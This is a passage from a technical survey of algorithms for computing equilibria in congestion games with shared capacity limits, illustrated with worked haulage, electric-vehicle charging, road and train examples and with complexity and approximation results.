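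Their first algorithm finds a variational Wardrop equilibrium with two nested loops:

1. The operator announces prices λ for the limits and a forecast z of the loads.
2. Each player finds the best choice in S_i, treating the forecast and the prices as fixed.
3. The operator adds up the responses to get X and changes the forecast to (1 − 1/h)z + (1/h)X in round h. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast settles.
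4. The operator changes the prices to max(0, λ + τ(GX − b)) and starts again.

The averaging in step 3 prevents the forecast from jumping the way the loads did in the two-slot example. The forecast would approach (8, 2) there, but averaging would not stop the responses from jumping between the slots, since consumers who care only about price always choose the cheaper one. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore assume that each player has a single best response, which changes gradually with the forecast, and that one of two further conditions holds. One is that a change in the forecast never causes a larger change in the response.

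The earlier version, in which consumers want 18 − p units at price p and slot 1 has a cap of 6, illustrates the outer loop. If the charge in slot 1 is κ, the inner equilibrium has X_1 = 8 − 2κ/3 and X_2 = 2 + κ/3. With τ = 1, each unit of excess load raises the charge by 1.

| Price updates so far | Charge in slot 1 | Load in slot 1 | Load in slot 2 | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
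| 1 | 2 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 6.22 | 2.89 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 6.07 | 2.96 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Each update removes two thirds of the remaining excess. With τ = 1½, a single update would reach the equilibrium. With τ = 3, the charge would alternate forever between 0 and 6, and the load between 8 and 4.

The convergence theorem requires F to be strongly monotone with some constant α, the sets S_i to be bounded, and

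τ < 2α/‖H‖²,

where H is the matrix that turns the players' choices into the loads under limit, so Hx = GX. If we treat the consumers in the example as one large price-taker, α and ‖H‖ are both 1, and the theorem allows any step below 2. This is cautious, since every step below 3 works. With more players, ‖H‖ is larger and the step must be smaller, because more people react to the same change in price.

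Without strong monotonicity, the price loop can fail to find an equilibrium. In the earlier example of a one-hour road with capacity 1 and a two-hour road, both units of traffic take the first road at any toll worth less than an hour and the second at any higher toll. The toll can hover around one hour while the load on the first road keeps jumping between 2 and 0.

Grammatico's method also uses best responses but has no inner loop. The coordinator broadcasts one vector of incentives and adjusts it using only the average response. Convergence requires strongly convex private costs but not a monotone game, and there may be several equilibria. However, Grammatico's definition of equilibrium allows a charge even where the load is below the limit. Paccagnan and colleagues criticize an earlier single-loop scheme for the same feature, because its result need not be an equilibrium of the original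 game.

### Adjusting choices and prices together

The second algorithm of Paccagnan and colleagues updates choices and prices in the same round. Each player takes a small step against the marginal cost plus the charges, and then moves to the nearest point in S_i:

x_i ← nearest point in S_i to x_i − τ(∇_i f_i + Gᵀλ).

The operator then changes the prices to

λ ← max(0, λ + τ(G(2X_new − X_old) − b)).

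The expression 2X_new − X_old is the load that would result if the latest change were repeated, so the price responds slightly ahead of the load. This method, called an asymmetric projection algorithm, leads to a variational Nash equilibrium if each player includes the own-load term in ∇_i f_i, and to a variational Wardrop equilibrium otherwise. For the Nash version, players need to know both the current unit cost and how steeply it rises.

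F must again be strongly monotone, and it must not change too fast. If L is the largest rate at which marginal costs change with the players' choices, the step must satisfy

τ < (−L² + √(L⁴ + 4α²‖H‖²)) / (2α‖H‖²).

For the haulage firms α = 1, L = 3 and ‖H‖² = 2, so τ must be below about 0.108. Suppose τ = 0.1, the price starts at zero, and the firms start at (2, 0), where turn-taking got stuck. Firm 1's marginal cost is 0 and firm 2's is −2, so only firm 2 changes its choice, and the firms move to (2, 0.2). The projected load is 2·2.2 − 2 = 2.4, which exceeds the capacity by 0.4, so the price rises to 0.04. In the next round the firms move to (1.976, 0.356).

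From then on the gap between the firms shrinks by a tenth each round, and they approach the equal split. But the price rises slowly, so the load peaks at 2.49 in the sixth round, about 25% above capacity, and takes about 50 rounds to come within 1% of capacity.

When the game is monotone but not strongly monotone, Paccagnan and colleagues use the extragradient method. Each round takes a trial step, then uses the marginal costs at the trial point to compute the actual step, so choices and prices must be computed twice per round.

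### Charging cars and crossing Oldenburg

In the electric-vehicle study, each car chooses how much to charge in each of 24 time slots. The cars need different amounts of energy, between 0.5 and 1.5 units, and each can charge only during its own randomly chosen interval, at a maximum rate between 1 and 5. The price of electricity is 0.15 times the square root of total consumption divided by production capacity. Total charging may not exceed 0.55 kilowatts times the number of cars.

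Without that cap, the cars would fill the night-time dip in other demand and keep total consumption constant overnight. With 100 cars, the single-loop algorithm found a variational Nash equilibrium in which consumption reached the cap in the middle of the night. The theory covers this case because the price curve flattens as consumption rises. If the curve bent upwards too sharply, F might not be monotone for players who account for their own effect on the price, and the algorithm would no longer be guaranteed to find an equilibrium. An operator could then compute a Wardrop equilibrium instead.

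Paccagnan and colleagues also checked whether the shadow prices were unique, since car owners may be reluctant to pay a price that could equally well have been different. The prices are unique if at least one car charges at a rate strictly between zero and its maximum in every slot where the cap is reached and in at least one slot where it isn't. This condition held in all their simulations.

The two algorithms were compared on a version with quadratic costs, with ten runs for each population size. The number of rounds did not seem to grow with the number of cars. The single-loop method needed fewer strategy updates, but the nested method needed far fewer price updates. Each strategy update is also simpler in the single-loop method, because the player takes one step instead of solving an optimisation problem.

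The road study uses a map of Oldenburg with 175 junctions and 213 roads. Sixty drivers have random origins and destinations, and each dislikes deviating from the route that would be shortest on empty roads. Free-flow speeds are 50 kilometres an hour on main roads and 30 on the others, and the rush lasts two hours. Paccagnan and colleagues used the single-loop algorithm to compute the Wardrop equilibria for the earlier comparison of queueing times with and without a cap. With these settings, the guarantee for the Nash version requires at least 17 drivers.

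The published parameters are hard to reconcile with queues of several minutes. They allow each road to carry about one vehicle every four seconds, or about 1,800 in two hours, but the whole simulated city has only 60 drivers. Each simulated driver may represent many cars, or a parameter may be misprinted, and in either case the reported queueing times are not a forecast for Oldenburg.

### Limits broken along the way

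In both hand calculations, the load exceeded the limit for many rounds because the price rises only after the operator sees, or projects, an excess. This does no harm if computers run the rounds by exchanging messages the evening before, and the cars start charging only after the calculation finishes. But if each round is a day or a minute of actual charging, each excess is an actual overload. A transformer may tolerate a brief overload, but protective equipment can disconnect a line long before the price settles.

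One remedy is to calculate with a slightly lower limit. If the operator in the two-slot example aims for 5.9 instead of 6, the loads in slot 1 are 8, 6.6, 6.13 and 5.98, so the true limit holds after three updates. The operator could also start with a charge that is too high. At a charge of 6 the load in slot 1 is 4, and with τ = 1 it rises towards 6 without exceeding it. This second remedy is harder to use with ramp limits in both directions, because a price that is far too high for one direction can push the loads past the limit in the other.

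Barrier methods keep the players' choices within the limits throughout. The algorithm in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* starts from a feasible profile and adds a logarithmic barrier like the earlier one for road capacities. Players update their choices simultaneously, taking smaller steps when a limit is close. For games with a potential, the method comes within ε of an equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. Each player needs only the slopes of their own payoff and of the shared constraints. In the haulage example, the penalty −η ln(2 − X) has the same slope, η/(2 − X), for both firms, so the process moves towards a nearly equal split.

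The difficulty is finding a feasible starting point. With divisible use and linear limits, a linear programme finds one, but it may lie exactly on a limit, where the penalty is infinite. Power engineers have a similar aim when they control generators directly, with no game involved. *Distributed Automatic Generation Control subject to Ramp-Rate-Limits* (2025) is about keeping to the limits at every step and not only at the end, which its full title calls "anytime feasibility".

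### Filling trains

The transit model of Harks and colleagues, in which passengers already on board have priority, needs different algorithms. The easiest case is when all passengers have the same origin, destination and starting time. The algorithm for this case finds a route with the earliest possible arrival and sends passengers along it until a train is full on some stretch of its route. It then removes that stretch and searches again.

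If several routes arrive equally early, the algorithm works backwards from the destination and, wherever possible, selects the option in which the group is already on the train rather than just boarding. Other passengers then cannot displace the group. The running time grows at most with the square of the size of the timetable network, and the method also works for several groups with a common destination.

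With different destinations, there may be no route that is safe from every other route. Harks and colleagues give an exact method that guesses which stretches are full and uses linear programming to check whether an equilibrium fits the guess. It always finishes, but each additional stretch doubles the number of possible guesses. In their data, the Hamburg suburban railway alone has more than 27,000 stretches a day.

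A heuristic proposed for practical use starts with everybody travelling by an outside option, such as a car, and repeatedly moves passengers to faster routes that they are able to board. If a move overfills a train further down the line, the passengers who board there have to give way, and the heuristic assigns them the best remaining route. The process can cycle. Choosing the next move at random sometimes prevents this, and otherwise the heuristic has to restart.

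| | Hamburg suburban railway | Swiss long-distance trains |
|---|---|---|
| Stations | 68 | 140 |
| Train runs | 1,512 | 2,772 |
| Passengers a day | 750,000 | 1,347,686 |
| Groups of passengers | 219,240 | 2,609,712 |
| Largest excess of mean travel time over the optimum | 3.3% | 7.4% |

At actual demand, the heuristic found an equilibrium in less than 30 seconds on both networks, with a mean travel time less than 1% above the optimum. The larger gaps in the table occurred at higher demand, where the number of steps also rises steeply. In Hamburg, it rose from 1,015 at actual demand to more than 10 million at 2.5 times that demand.

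These results probably understate crowding. Harks and colleagues had only daily totals, so they spread passengers evenly over the day, without a rush hour, and gave every train 1,000 places. In theory, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Harks and colleagues also give examples in which there is no equilibrium for the heuristic to find if passengers can choose their departure time or if they dislike changing trains.

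### Without an operator, or without a model

Researchers have recently tried to reduce what the operator and the players have to know. Tatarenko and colleagues use no shadow prices. Their method adds to the players' marginal costs a smooth penalty for exceeding the limits, and gradually increases the penalty's weight relative to those costs. Throughout, each player only has to stay within its own set S_i.

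For the haulage firms, a quadratic penalty with weight w gives a load of 2 + 2/(3 + 2w). The road is therefore overloaded at every finite weight, by 0.087 units at w = 10 and by 0.01 at w = 100. As w grows, the implied price, w times the excess, approaches the true shadow price of 1.

The squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(2/3) after t rounds, or 1/t if the limits are linear and the individual sets have flat sides. Halving the distance takes eight times as many rounds in the first case and four times as many in the second. A version without an operator also achieves 1/t when the individual sets are bounded. Its players exchange messages only with their neighbours in a communication network, but each has to keep an estimate of everybody's choice, which is demanding with a million households. The approach is most useful for limits that are not linear in the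 loads, such as voltage margins, because price methods with a fixed step lose their guarantees there.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives an algorithm for players who do not know their cost functions. They observe only their own costs and how far the loads are above or below each limit. Players vary their choices at random, use the resulting costs to estimate which direction is better, and pay a price that rises with the excess. With one observation per round, the error bound after t rounds falls almost as fast as 1/t^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. A second observation per round improves the rate to almost 1/t^(1/2), so halving the bound takes about four times as many. These guarantees require linear limits and a strongly monotone game. The random trials respect each player's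 own limits but can violate the shared ones.

Other methods are judged by regret, which is a player's total cost minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibria Learning for Online Stochastic Aggregative Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs no central coordinator and lets costs and shared limits change over time. Regret over T rounds grows only slightly faster than √T, so average regret tends to zero. The paper also bounds violations of the limits, and its results don't require strong monotonicity. However, low regret is a weaker guarantee than convergence, because the players' choices may keep changing.

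Averages of the load call for the same caution. In *Resource-Aware Control via Dynamic Pricing for Congestion Game with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche, 2020), each resource sets its price from its own load, and players gradually shift towards options that have been cheap so far. The average violation after n rounds falls in proportion to 1/√n. However, this measure adds up load minus capacity over all rounds and only then replaces a negative total with zero, so spare capacity on one day cancels an overload on another. The haulage firms that alternate between loads of 4 and 0 on a road with capacity 2 therefore have an average violation of zero. Such cancelling may be acceptable for a monthly energy budget, but not for a power line.

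An operator may also want to choose the tariff, knowing that consumers will respond with an equilibrium. *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (2026) studies a grid company that sets the next day's 24 hourly network charges for an energy community with a shared load limit, and assumes that the community reaches a variational equilibrium. In a similar model of electricity trading between neighbours, *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) finds that the same prices can lead to several equilibria with very different costs for the community. Its algorithm therefore sets the prices and also steers the players towards a preferred equilibrium.

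### When computation is hard

All the fast methods above rely on a potential, monotonicity or some other special structure. For general games, the relevant measure of difficulty is PPAD, a class of problems in which a particular combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). The hardest problems in the class are called PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players and no shared limits.

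The problem can remain in PPAD when shared limits are added. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that a broad family of generalized equilibrium problems belongs to this class. The paper also cites an earlier result for linear limits where the other players' choices affect only how much of each limit is left for a player. Aggregate limits have this form, and a solution in rational numbers always exists in the setting of that result.

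Limits can nevertheless make an easy problem hard. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Such equilibria are usually easy to compute without shared limits. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that shared limits make the problem PPAD-complete, even for two players and approximate solutions. In their construction, a limit forces one player to use each action as often as an opponent does. This cancels the advantage of coordination and makes the problem as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The games in the proof are not congestion games, so the result doesn't contradict the fast algorithms for monotone congestion games.

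If players cannot split their demand and all have the same size, Rosenthal's potential ensures that players who move one at a time eventually stop, but this may take exponentially many moves. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general congestion games, even without limits. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, and no efficient algorithm is known for its hardest problems either. With players of different sizes, even finding a feasible profile can be NP-hard. Harks and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute an equilibrium in the transit model with several destinations.

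## Approximating games with thousands of players

Even a fast algorithm takes longer when there are more players. With 2,000 cars and 24 hours, it has to find 48,000 numbers, one for each car in each hour. A modeller can reduce the computation by treating the players as a continuum and then merging those who resemble one another. Both steps change the game, so the modeller needs to know how far they move the equilibrium.

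### How a player's effect on the price fades

The example of the two haulage firms extends to any number of firms. Let I firms share 4 units of traffic equally. The long road takes 4 hours, the short road takes X hours and has capacity 2, and firm i's cost is again x_i(X − 4). In the variational equilibrium, each firm sends 2/I units over the short road. A little more traffic there would save the firm

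4 − X − x_i = 2 − 2/I

hours per unit, and this is the shadow price. For a continuum of drivers the own-load term x_i vanishes, so the shadow price is 2, the difference between the two travel times.

| Number of firms | Shadow price of the capacity | Load with no capacity limit | Load with a toll of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.64 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 1.98 |
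| 1,000 | 1.998 | 3.996 | 1.998 |
| Continuum | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last column shows the result when an operator calculates the toll for a continuum of firms but charges it to a finite number. Ten firms leave 9% of the capacity unused, because each already limits its traffic to avoid delaying its own lorries. With 1,000 firms, about 0.1% is unused. This error keeps the load within a capacity limit, but it would leave the load just short of a required minimum.

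The other generalized equilibria remain as the number of players grows. However many firms there are, half could send all their traffic over the short road and the other half none. Every firm would then value another unit of road space at between 2 − 4/I and 2 hours, so these values converge as I grows, although the firms' shares of the road still differ. Similarly, if there were a thousand copies of each of the two households in the wrong time slots, both slots would still be full and no household could move alone. The convergence results below on distances between equilibria therefore apply only to variational equilibria.

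### Two bounds and their constants

Paccagnan and colleagues consider M players whose costs depend on the average load instead of the total. The haulage example takes this form if each firm has 4 units of its own and the travel time on the short road, in hours, equals the number of units on it divided by the number of firms. This is the same game on a larger scale, with a road that widens as firms join.

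The bounds use two constants, R and L, that must not depend on M. R is the length of the longest choice vector available to any player. L is the most that a player's cost can change per unit of change in the average load, with the player's own choice fixed. In the example, both are 4.

In this setting, a Wardrop equilibrium is a state in which no player has a cheaper permitted choice if the average load stays fixed. The players still have to respect the limit, but they ignore their own effect on the price. When one player changes choice, the average moves by at most 2R/M, so the neglected effect on that player's cost is at most

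ε = 2RL/M.

A Wardrop equilibrium is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can save more than ε by making a permitted change alone. With 100 haulage firms, ε is 0.32 hours. If the short road has no capacity limit, every firm sends all its traffic along it in the Wardrop equilibrium. By withdrawing half of its traffic, a firm can save at most 0.04 hours of its total travel time of 16 hours, so it has little reason to change.

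Small savings do not imply that the choices are close to those in a Nash equilibrium, since very different choices can cost nearly the same. To bound the distance, Paccagnan and colleagues assume that the game is strongly monotone with constant α, for either the Nash or the Wardrop version of the marginal costs. As shown earlier, a change of length η in the marginal costs then moves the equilibrium by at most η/α. Ignoring the own-load term changes each player's marginal costs by at most L/M, and over M players these changes form a vector of length at most L/√M. The variational Nash equilibrium x and the variational Wardrop equilibrium x* therefore satisfy

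‖x − x*‖ ≤ L/(α√M).

This is stronger than it looks, because the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of all players' squared differences. If every player's choice differed by a fixed amount, the left-hand side would grow with √M. Jacquot, Wan and colleagues (2019) extend the result to costs with kinks in *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints*. They also point out that both the average difference per player and the difference between the average loads are at most L/(αM).

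The constant α may itself depend on M, and the bound tends to zero only if α√M grows without limit. This fails for the haulage firms, who care only about travel time. Their Nash marginal costs are strongly monotone with α = 1/M, so the bound is 4√M and gets worse as firms join. For such players, Paccagnan and colleagues bound the difference between the average loads by

√(2RL/(αM)),

where α now measures how steeply the price rises with the average load. It is 1 in the example, so the bound for 100 firms is 0.57. Without a capacity limit, the true difference is 0.04. Halving the bound takes four times as many firms, whereas about twice as many are enough to halve the true difference.

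Paccagnan and colleagues know of only one earlier bound on this distance, for congestion games in which the population grows by adding exact copies of the existing players. Their own bound allows the added players to have different costs and limits.

### Finite games that approximate a continuum

Jacquot and Wan work in the opposite direction, starting with a continuum in which every household may be different and looking for simpler games whose equilibria approach its variational Wardrop equilibrium. These games are useful because a profile of the continuum is a function on an interval, and a computer cannot search over such functions directly.

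In the 2018 version, Jacquot and Wan divide the continuum into groups and let one finite player decide for each group. As the groups become smaller and more numerous, four quantities have to shrink to zero:

- δ, the largest distance between a household's set of choices and that of its representative, after scaling for the size of the group;
- d, the largest difference between their marginal costs;
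- e, the largest effect of a representative's own load on its marginal costs;
- D, the distance between the set of permitted loads in the finite game and the set A in the original.

The distance between two sets is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other set. If unit costs rise at a rate of at least β, the loads X̂ of a variational Nash equilibrium of the finite game satisfy

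‖X̂ − X*‖² ≤ [(3B + 1)K max(D, δ) + (2R + 1)(d + e)]/β.

Here B is an upper bound on the marginal costs, R again limits the size of the choices, and K = (R + 1)/ρ, where ρ is a safety margin that only games with aggregate constraints need.

The margin comes from a difficulty in the proof, which is that the equilibrium of the finite game may not be feasible for the original households. Paccagnan and colleagues avoid this because they compare two equilibria over the same feasible profiles, so each is a permitted alternative to the other. Without an aggregate constraint, one could move every household to the nearest choice in its own set, but here these separate moves can break the shared limit.

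Suppose average consumption in a cheap hour is limited to 0.5 units per household. In the finite game, half the households use their minimum of 0.2 units and the others use 0.8. If the first group's true minimum is 0.25, moving its members to the nearest permitted choice raises the average to 0.525, which exceeds the limit. The second group would have to use less, but the procedure leaves their choices unchanged because they are already permitted.

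Jacquot and Wan solve this with an interior profile, in which every household is some distance from the edge of its own set and the load is some distance inside the shared limits. In the example, the two groups could use 0.4 and 0.5 units in this profile. Mixing one quarter of it with three quarters of the old profile gives 0.25 and 0.725, with an average of 0.4875, so both kinds of limit hold. The smaller the margin ρ, the more of the interior profile the proof has to mix in, and the weaker the bound.

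In the 2019 version, Jacquot and Wan represent each group by a population of identical nonatomic players instead of one large player, which removes the term e. They illustrate the method with thirty million French households, whose flexible energy use is spread evenly between 0 and 20 kilowatt-hours per household, for a total of 300 million kilowatt-hours. If the peak price rises twice as fast with load as the off-peak price, households use 200 million kilowatt-hours off-peak and 100 million at the peak.

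Jacquot and Wan then divide the population into equal groups and deliberately give every household as much flexible energy as the largest user in its group. With 100 groups, both loads come out 1% too high, an error of about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours in the load vector, compared with a theoretical bound of 85 million. Using the middle household of each group instead would have given exactly the right loads. The example has no aggregate constraint, so it does not test the margin.

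### Merging similar players

A grid company usually starts with a long list of actual customers, not with a continuum. Wan and colleagues approximate such a game in three steps:

1. They replace each player by a population of nonatomic players with the same options and preferences. This removes the own-load term but leaves as many unknowns as before.
2. They sort these populations into a small number of groups, and give each group one common set of choices and one common benefit function.
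3. They compute a variational Wardrop equilibrium in which all members of a group make the same choice.

With 100 groups and 24 hours, the game has 2,400 unknowns instead of 48,000. The limits still apply to the whole population's load, with each group's choice counted once for every member.

For I players and T time slots, the error in the total loads is at most

√(K′/β) + Im√(2TC/(βI)), with K′ = 2Im(3Bδ/ρ + d).

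In this formula, m is the length of the longest possible choice, while β and C are the smallest and largest slopes of the unit costs. B again bounds the marginal costs. Within groups, δ measures how much the sets of choices differ, and d measures how much the marginal private benefits differ. ρ is again the margin of an interior profile, and the formula requires δ to be less than half of ρ.

The first term is the error from merging players into groups. It is zero if the members of each group are identical, however many there are. Otherwise, the differences between members must shrink to a quarter of their size to halve the error. The second term is the error from ignoring each player's own effect on the price. This error per player falls in proportion to 1/√I.

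Finding the best groups is NP-hard. Wan and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering method that divides vectors into a chosen number of groups and tries to keep the vectors in each group close to their average. It is fast, but it minimises squared differences between the players' parameters rather than the bound.

A group's choice may be impossible for some of its members. Suppose that at four in the morning one car can charge at up to 4 kilowatts and another is on the road. If the two form a group, the average car can charge at up to 2 kilowatts, so the merged game may schedule charging for the car on the road. The method therefore predicts loads and prices, not individual timetables. To obtain timetables, an operator could send the prices to the cars and let each find its own best plan.

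### Two thousand electric cars

Wan and colleagues test the method on 2,000 electric cars over 24 hours. They draw each car's characteristics uniformly at random from a range for each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy needed | 1 to 30 kilowatt-hours |
| Length of the charging window | 4 to 24 hours |
| Minimum use in each hour of the window | From zero to the even rate |
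| Maximum use in each hour of the window | From the even rate to the car's whole need |
| Weight on the preferred plan | 1 to 10 |

The even rate is the energy needed divided by the length of the window. Every owner prefers to charge as early and as fast as possible, and incurs a quadratic loss for departing from that plan. The price starts at 1 and follows the kinked tariff described earlier. The shared limits are the hourly cap of 1,400 and the limit of 50 on the difference between the first and last hours.

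Wan and colleagues sort the cars into 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 populations. For comparison, they compute a variational Nash equilibrium of the full game, which is feasible here only because each car's constraints are simple. They use the projection algorithm described earlier, with step sizes proportional to 1/k in round k, and stop when choices and prices together change by no more than 0.001 in a round.

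On one processor core, the full game took 3 hours and 26 minutes, more than six times as long as the game with 100 populations. Sorting the cars took under ten seconds. Each round takes time proportional to the number of populations, and the smaller game had a twentieth as many. It presumably needed more rounds, since otherwise it would have run about 20 times faster than the full game.

The time saved matters most to an operator comparing tariffs, because each tariff requires computing a new equilibrium. A hundred tariffs would take about two weeks with the full game and less than two and a half days with 100 populations.

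Wan and colleagues report the error inconsistently. In their introduction, they give a relative error of less than 2% for the version that is six times faster. In their results section, they give an error of 2% to 5% for the loads and call it significant. These figures are nearly compatible if the error with 100 populations is close to 2%. Jacquot and colleagues repeat the lower figure and describe it as a normalised distance to the equilibrium.

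Most of the error probably comes from merging, because the own-load term has little effect. For a car that uses 2 units in an hour, the term is equivalent to calculating the price for a load 2 units higher, and the loads here are mostly above 1,000. The theoretical bound is too loose to help identify the main source of error. With choices of up to 30 units, its second term alone is about 20,000, roughly three times the length of the whole load vector.

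The part of the bound that concerns merging does not strictly cover this simulation either. The proof requires the choices of each car and its group to lie in the same plane, or the higher-dimensional equivalent. The choices of a car that needs 10 units and one that needs 12 lie in parallel planes, so the two cars have no plan in common. The measured error is therefore evidence only about this example and does not confirm the theorem.

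The comparison has two weaknesses. When the steps shrink from round to round, small changes late in the calculation do not prove that an equilibrium is near. The full game may also not be monotone, because the price has kinks, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the game's equilibrium.

The cap also makes a small relative error easier to achieve. The cars need about 31,000 units and the cap allows 33,600 over the day, so the load can be more than 300 units below the cap in only about a third of the hours. However, Wan and colleagues regard their evenly spread characteristics as a kind of worst case for grouping. A fleet with a few common car models and working hours should be easier to divide into similar groups.

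The simulation has no ramp limits within the day. The theory covers them, but they would be a harder test because small errors in two loads can produce a large error in their difference. Suppose the merged game predicts loads of 1,300 and 1,350 in consecutive hours, so the increase exactly meets a ramp limit of 50. If the operator charges the resulting prices and the actual loads are 2% lower in the first hour and 2% higher in the second, the load rises by 103, more than twice the limit.
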